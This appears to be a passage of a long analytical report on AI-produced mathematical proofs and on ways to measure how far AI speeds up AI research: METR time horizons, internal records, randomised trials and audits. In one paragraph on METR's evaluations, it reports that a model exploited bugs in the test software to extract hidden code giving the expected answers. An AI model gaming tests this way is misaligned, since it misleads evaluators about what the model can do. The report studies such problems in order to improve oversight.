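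Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. The two counts probably overlap, so they don't fully confirm each other. Some counterexamples also require much more than a search. The Navier–Stokes blow-up is a counterexample to the claim that smooth flows stay smooth, but no simulation can display an infinite speed. In 2013, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder that seemed to be heading for a blow-up under the related Euler equations. Such simulations can help mathematicians decide where to look, but they still have to prove that the speed becomes infinite.

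OpenAI's model did search in another sense, since it tried about 4,000 problems in October to get its 372 results. By OpenAI's count, it fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. That is remarkable for problems that had defeated specialists, but it also means that solving one problem is weak evidence that the model can solve the next. The 6% rate is in some ways more informative than the famous theorems, because a list of 4,000 open problems is closer to the large random sample that a behavioural test needs.

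### Inherited and new ideas

The nine-line statement from October concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all have a real part of exactly 1/2, and so lie on a single line. In August, an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic acknowledged that this result drew on decades of research by mathematicians.

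OpenAI's model instead proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. A zero with real part β adds a wave of height roughly x^β to the error in the standard prediction of the number of primes up to x, so the proof limits that error to about x^(7/8). There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the new limit on the error there is roughly 10²¹. The Riemann hypothesis would lower it to roughly 10¹². Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region near real part 1 that narrows as the imaginary part grows.

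Much of this argument is old. Riemann connected the zeros with the primes in 1859. He also showed that the zeros are symmetrical about the centre line, so a proof that rules out zeros in the right-hand eighth also rules them out in the left-hand eighth. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. It also proves a new sieve, which estimates how many numbers remain after removing the multiples of small primes. For example, removing the multiples of 2, 3 and 5 from the numbers up to 30 leaves eight.

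This looks like recombination, since specialists already had both methods, and one reaction that Leech and colleagues quote on the paper's originality is "nothing much". But specialists had not made the methods work together, and the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. So even if a model only recombines known methods, the combinations can go well beyond what experts think possible. OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure, which used about three hours of computing per result, so it may have taken a much longer search.

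Another October proof departed further from the standard plan. Since 1970, mathematicians have known that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about fractions, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, remained open. The standard plan was to find an equation that has a solution in fractions exactly when some fraction t is a whole number. Equations can pick out some properties this way. For example, t = a² + b² + c² + d² has a solution in fractions exactly when t is not negative. An equation that picked out whole numbers would turn any algorithm for fractions into one for whole numbers, which is impossible. Nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof doesn't use such an equation and relies instead on two other new results from the same release. A system that could only follow the standard plan would have got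 stuck at the missing equation, as people did.

Specialists sometimes recognise where a method came from. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. The trick and two papers that used it turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer says could not be farther apart. Sauer still called the solutions "deeply creative", and noted that mathematicians, too, are said to have only a few tricks that they reuse. If transferring a method to a distant problem is a sign of insight in a person, it is hard to dismiss the same transfer in a model just because the method was in its training data.

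Nobody can yet tell which ideas in Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis are old and which are new. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". In March, Tao had said that people prize the problem because they are fairly sure a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Either Claude found something like that or the experts were wrong about what the problem required. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, takes the second possibility seriously. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Nguyen writes that if famous problems turn out to be solvable with enough computing, that is itself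 a discovery about the problems.

### Unpublished work and missing credit

Rumours about the origins of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof were circulating among mathematicians before the company announced it, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Live Science reports that Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of adopting the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

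The two accounts could both be partly true, because someone can hear that an approach is promising without seeing the work. If Buckmaster is right, people found the strategy and the agents turned it into a complete proof. That would still take a great deal of reasoning, since Buckmaster and Alpöge were still working on their own proof, but it would be weaker evidence that AI can choose a strategy. If OpenAI is right, two groups arrived at related approaches separately, which happens fairly often among mathematicians because they read the same papers.

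Outsiders have little evidence for judging such cases. OpenAI published the prompts and short summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its October proofs. For the others, readers can't tell whether the prompt suggested a method.

The evidence on Yang–Mills is firmer, because a committee of five outside experts examined the proof and accepted it in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in "Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory" (November 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof rests on. Missing credit makes a model look more inventive than it is, and only specialists are likely to notice. But the earlier work had not settled the question, so the model must have added something.

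An unpublished human proof may also exist for the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a draft with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Masullo wrote it without AI, and mathematicians are still checking the draft, which is now 900 pages long. It shows that a problem with no published proof may already have an unpublished one, though the draft's existence is not evidence that Claude had access to it.

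### Solving and understanding

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration against AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reproduces the text. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying until students could learn it. The medallists fear that large numbers of rushed proofs, with poor explanations and missing citations, will break this link between solving problems and understanding them.

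People can learn from a problem without solving it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He started by looking at the differences between successive cubes, and found that the differences between those differences went up by 6 each time. Further experiments suggested that, in general, repeated differences of nth powers end in the constant n × (n − 1) × … × 1. He failed to prove the theorem but learned a piece of mathematics that he would not have learned if a machine had supplied the answer.

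Nguyen's reply to the declaration is the most persuasive, because it accepts that understanding is the point. Nguyen argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that mathematicians already build on results they haven't fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, took decades and runs to thousands of pages, and no individual can fully absorb it. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, writes in the other response that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they produce, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing them.

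The comparison with finite simple groups is limited because people wrote that proof, so somebody understood each part of it at some time, whereas nobody had understood the parts of Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it was produced. That difference concerns what people have learned and leaves open whether the models reason. The declaration even refers to "AI-conceived ideas". A valid new proof does well by the behavioural criterion, and its steps follow the structure of the problem. The 250,000 pages are a more relevant worry, because a mathematician who understood an argument could normally pick out its main ideas, and Claude apparently could not do that in a form Alpöge could use.

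### From proofs to AI research

Williams suggests that proving the Riemann hypothesis may be similar to the mathematical optimisation that makes AI models more capable. If so, AI progress could speed up. But Williams also suggests that AI's ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

A failed attempt at a proof wastes only the computing used on it. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each October result used between $100 and $1,000 of computing, so OpenAI could afford a model that failed on nine out of ten problems. Lean can then check which proofs are valid. But no program can prove that a new training method will produce a better model, so researchers have to train a model and test it, and chance affects the result.

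Suppose a model has 1,000 ideas for improving training and 9% of them work, about the share of problems on which OpenAI's model got a result. A check as reliable as Lean would pass only those 90. An experiment that passes every good idea, but also 5% of the bad ones by chance, would pass about 136, and a third of those would be useless. If each experiment took 24 GPU-hours, as some of the SDPO runs did, testing every idea once would take 24,000 GPU-hours, eight times what Epoch AI gave each agent in InnovationEval.

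Lean can also catch mistakes while a model is working. If it catches each one immediately, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time can retry the failed steps and finish 200 steps in about 202 attempts on average. A very long formal proof is therefore not evidence that a model could work as reliably on a research project where a mistake made in the first week is not discovered until the third month.

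People also chose the mathematical problems, and had stated most of them clearly long before any AI tried them. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told The Washington Post that the models are weak at understanding why anyone is working on a problem, and that they lack "broader agendas". An AI researcher has to decide which problems are worth the compute, and agents have so far done badly at open-ended projects that depend on such decisions.

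The parts of AI research that resemble mathematics, such as finding algorithms that take provably fewer steps, should benefit most. But a better theorem does not always produce a faster program. The October results include a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout computing. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, does not expect anyone to deploy it soon. The standard method takes about n × log n steps for n data points, and the new one reduces the power of the logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. For a trillion data points, this saves less than one step in a trillion. Aaronson is confident that some of the ideas in the October papers would find practical uses once people understood them. In the meantime, a company that wants cheaper training would gain more from an unproved change that makes its code 1% faster.

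## What could be measured to track AI-driven research better?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work AI can do by itself. By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the strongest models. Even a precise time horizon would not show how much AI speeds up a company's research, so researchers have proposed measuring the research itself.

### How METR fits a time horizon

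METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, typically about four attempts per task, and averages the times of the successful ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure. An AI model then makes several attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

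log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). If α = 6, β = 0.6 and t is in minutes, that horizon is 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. The same model's 80% horizon is about 3.4 hours.

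The estimate is precise only if METR has plenty of tasks near the model's limit. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the current set take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Suppose the model in the example tries 31 unrelated tasks of 17 hours each. Its success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 68% depending on which tasks METR happened to choose, which corresponds to horizons from about 7 to 40 hours. More attempts at the same tasks would not help much, because GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

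When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating makes the problem worse. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited bugs in the test software, for example by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours when counting these attempts as failures, 71 hours when discarding them, and over 270 hours when counting them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

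The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, but this possible bias remains untested.

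AI time horizons can also double at a steady rate while ability improves unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### METR's November 2026 update

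Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements of public models in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks that require judgement. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on judgement than on coding.

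In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers didn't consider any of them useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a standard METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In another task, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

These tasks are closer to the decisions that AI research depends on, but progress on them is harder to track over time. The scores depend on judges, who would have to apply the same standard every year. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Longer tasks with clear answers are expensive to time. If four people each spent 160 hours on a task at $100 an hour, timing it would cost $64,000, and 30 such tasks would cost almost $2 million. Estimating how long people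 would take is much cheaper, but it adds the kind of uncertainty that ErnestScribbler examined.

Companies can also measure success on work their staff need done. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal results with horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to use the extrapolations as a guide to AI research. It doesn't show that METR's own measurements were wrong, because METR has always said that its tasks are tidier than real work and require less background knowledge.

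### Records that companies could keep

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how much research AI does, how fast AI is improving and whether people can still oversee the work. The table shows six of them, each with one way it could mislead.

| Measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score | The pace of software progress | It doesn't identify the cause |
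| Compute as a share of research spending | Computation replacing human labour | It also rises when chips get more expensive |
| Share of compute that runs AI models inside the company | AI doing more of the research | Agents may be doing low-value work |
| Researchers' time on each activity | Which work AI is taking over, and how much time goes to review | Software may not detect thinking |
| Actions AI may take without human approval | How much autonomy AI has | Staff may not use the permissions |
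| Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Whether review is keeping up | Nobody counts the defects that nobody finds |

Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together. For example, if a company let AI make more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work were rising, that would be more worrying than either change alone. Most of the measures would need help from the companies, but outsiders could estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources. Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare safety research with capabilities research, because AI may speed up one more than the other.

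Measuring AI use against Epoch AI's list of over sixty research tasks would show where automation is happening. Economists usually study automation with O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs, but its descriptions of computer research are too vague to track AI research. Epoch AI's list separates tasks as specific as monitoring a training run and keeping the chips working. On its scale, 2 means that AI assists while a person does most of the work, 3 that AI does large parts under close direction, and 4 that AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Companies could use the list to sort their records of AI use or to ask staff how much AI helps with each task.

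The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and their average could be misleading. If AI scored 5 on 54 of 60 tasks and 1 on the other six, the average would be 4.6. But if those six tasks took up 40% of researchers' time and AI didn't speed them up, research could go at most 2.5 times as fast.

Weighting each task by the time it takes would help but would undervalue short decisions. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and their descriptions suggested that forming hypotheses and planning took much less time than coding and debugging but were just as important. An hour spent choosing the wrong experiment can waste a month of computing. A fixed list of tasks could also become outdated, since AI systems might not need to write each other memos, or might do research very differently from humans.

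### The OpenRSI Index

OpenRSI, a research community, is building a benchmark from training projects much larger than those in most tests of AI agents. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and an Amazon laboratory lead the effort, which is still in preview. An agent starts from a recipe that people developed, tries to improve it, and is scored on how far it surpasses the human result.

In one sample task, the agent designs an optimiser and tests it on six models with between 550 million and 2.5 billion weights. Training the smallest takes 17.6 GPU-hours and the largest 2,932. The task allows 18,432 GPU-hours per run, about six times what each agent had in InnovationEval. That is enough for over 1,000 trials of the smallest model but only about five of the full series. The agent therefore has to judge which gains on small models will hold on larger ones, which is central to the dispute over whether compute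 limits research. But even 2.5 billion weights is small for a frontier company.

The index uses fixed scoring programs, so it won't show whether an agent can choose a worthwhile problem. Its human recipes are also public, so an agent could beat one by recalling a later paper. To check for this, the organisers would need to compare the dates of each recipe's successors with the model's training cutoff, as Epoch AI did.

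### Randomly withholding AI

A company could estimate AI's effect on its own research by withholding AI from randomly chosen teams or during randomly chosen weeks. METR struggled to find developers willing to work without any AI, so a more realistic trial would withhold only the newest model.

Suppose 20 of a company's 100 research teams take part in a 24-week trial, divided into six pairs of two-week blocks. In each pair, a team uses the newest model for one block and a model from a year earlier for the other, in random order. Every team has the same compute budget in both blocks, so teams with the newer model can't use up everyone else's chips. Reviewers who don't know which model a team used count the experiments that produced a useful result. If chance typically changes the ratio of the two blocks' counts by a factor of 1.8, the 120 pairs would measure the average ratio to within about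 11%.

The main bias would come from people saving work for the weeks when they have the newest model. Say a team would complete 10 experiments with the older model and 15 with the newest. If it postpones three until it has the newest model, it completes 7 and 18, and the apparent uplift rises from a factor of 1.5 to 2.6. The company could reduce this bias by giving each team the same model for the whole trial, but it would then have only 20 teams to compare.

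The trial takes the newest model away for 10% of total team time, so the more the model helps, the more output the company loses. The loss over the period is about 3% if the model makes teams 1.5 times as productive, and 9% if it makes them ten times as productive. A company that believes AI is helping enormously therefore has the strongest reason to refuse the trial, especially if its rivals aren't running the same one.

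The result would measure the link between a model's capability and research productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues were least sure of. If the newer model scored 10 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index and made teams 1.8 times as productive, the gain would be about 6% per point. They estimate that self-sustaining acceleration requires about 15% per point, or a fourfold gain over the same 10 points.

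Chan and colleagues suggest a smaller experiment that compares people alone, AI alone and people with AI on the same research tasks. It would disrupt the company less, but the tasks would have to be short and clear enough for all three groups to attempt.

### Forecasting progress before the results are known

METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration after the models had been built and tested. Researchers could instead predict progress in advance from compute and staffing, then check whether the models exceed the prediction.

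The company would first fit a formula to its progress in the years before AI helped much with research. Every six months, it would enter its planned training compute, experiment compute and research staff into the formula to predict its best model's score six months later. An outside organisation would keep a dated copy of the forecast. After the six months, the company would test its best model on tasks it had agreed on beforehand.

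For example, the formula might predict a score of 160, with an 80% chance that the result falls between 156 and 164. A score of 168 could be luck, since even a good forecast should have about 10% of results land above its range. Three scores in a row above the range would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times, if the errors were independent. The company must not refit the formula to recent results, because its predictions would then include AI's contribution and the gap between predicted and actual scores would disappear.

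Any factor missing from the formula would look like an effect of AI. For instance, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 would have produced a series of results that beat the forecasts. Running the same study at several companies would help separate AI's effect from other causes, particularly if the companies began using agents heavily at different times. If each company started to beat its forecasts soon after its staff adopted agents, AI would be a more likely cause than a new training method they all discovered at the same time.

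This study would need the fewest resources of the three, perhaps a few weeks of staff time and some additional testing. A company might still refuse because disclosing its compute and hiring plans would help competitors guess what it will release next. If it has public shareholders, it may also not want a written forecast that its next model could miss.

### Tracing improvements to their origin

The third study would trace where each improvement to a model came from. Whenever a company changed its main training recipe, it would record who suggested the change, who designed and ran the tests, and who decided to adopt it. Two reviewers would separately check the records against dated messages and agent transcripts. The company would also train small models with and without the change to estimate the change's compute multiplier.

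Counting the improvements would not be enough, because they differ in size. Suppose a company adopts five in a year. One, thought of by a person, doubles efficiency. The other four, thought of by AI, each raise it by 19%, which compounds to another doubling. AI originated 80% of the improvements but accounts for only half of the gain.

The main source of bias is deciding who deserves credit. If a researcher had an idea years ago and tested it only because an agent could write the code in an hour, the person would get the credit in the record of ideas, even though AI made the discovery possible. Conversely, an idea from AI may have saved little time if a person would have had it the following week. Reviewers could estimate how much later a person would have had the idea, but they would be guessing. The study is therefore better for identifying what AI contributes than for measuring how much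 it speeds up progress. If repeated every year, it could show whether AI had moved from carrying out ideas to having the important ones.

Testing 50 changes, each with 1% of the compute of a full training run, would take half the compute of a full run. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because the study would produce a ranked list of the company's best training methods. The company could publish only the totals, but anyone checking them would have to see the list.

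### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can test public models but can't observe how a company uses its models internally. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) states that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks before its release, with ten business days of access. Such tests can show what a model can do, but not how fast the company would have progressed without it.

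The doubled pace that METR estimated in November doesn't necessarily contradict this. If AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. Readers can't verify such a small difference from a heavily redacted assessment.

The terms of access matter as much as the amount. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 tests, though METR approved the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In November, METR had the right to disclose Anthropic's redactions. With that right, METR can show readers how much they are taking on trust, though they still can't check the findings.

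An auditor could verify some claims without publishing secrets. The auditor could use payroll and computing bills to confirm the share of research spending that goes to compute. For the study of improvements, the auditor could check a random sample of records. If a company had wrongly classified 10% of them, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one error. The auditor would also need access to the training code, because a sample of records can't reveal an improvement that the company left out.

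All of this depends on the company's consent unless the law requires it. The main argument for requiring disclosure is that a company with alarming results has the most reason to keep them private. Voluntary reports also differ in what they measure, which makes companies hard to compare. Governments may also need the figures to decide how much human involvement to require in AI research.

The main argument against it is that the details could help other developers move faster, the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. Mandatory measures could also become less informative. If a high level of automation triggered stricter rules, a company could have someone formally approve each of an agent's decisions without really reviewing them. Time-tracking would intrude on researchers' privacy, and a badly designed law might lead companies to stop keeping records they don't want to hand over.

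Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry totals. They suggest starting with the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, and the two measures of compute spending and use. Confidential reporting avoids most of the harm from publishing trade secrets, but totals offer limited protection when few companies report. If only two do, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's.

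It seems worth requiring companies to report confidentially any figures that they already have and an auditor can check, such as spending and compute use. The case for requiring the three studies is weaker, because nobody has shown that they work at a frontier company. A law could instead require companies to keep the dated records that such studies would need. Without those records, an evaluator who arrives two years later will have to rely on what the staff remember.
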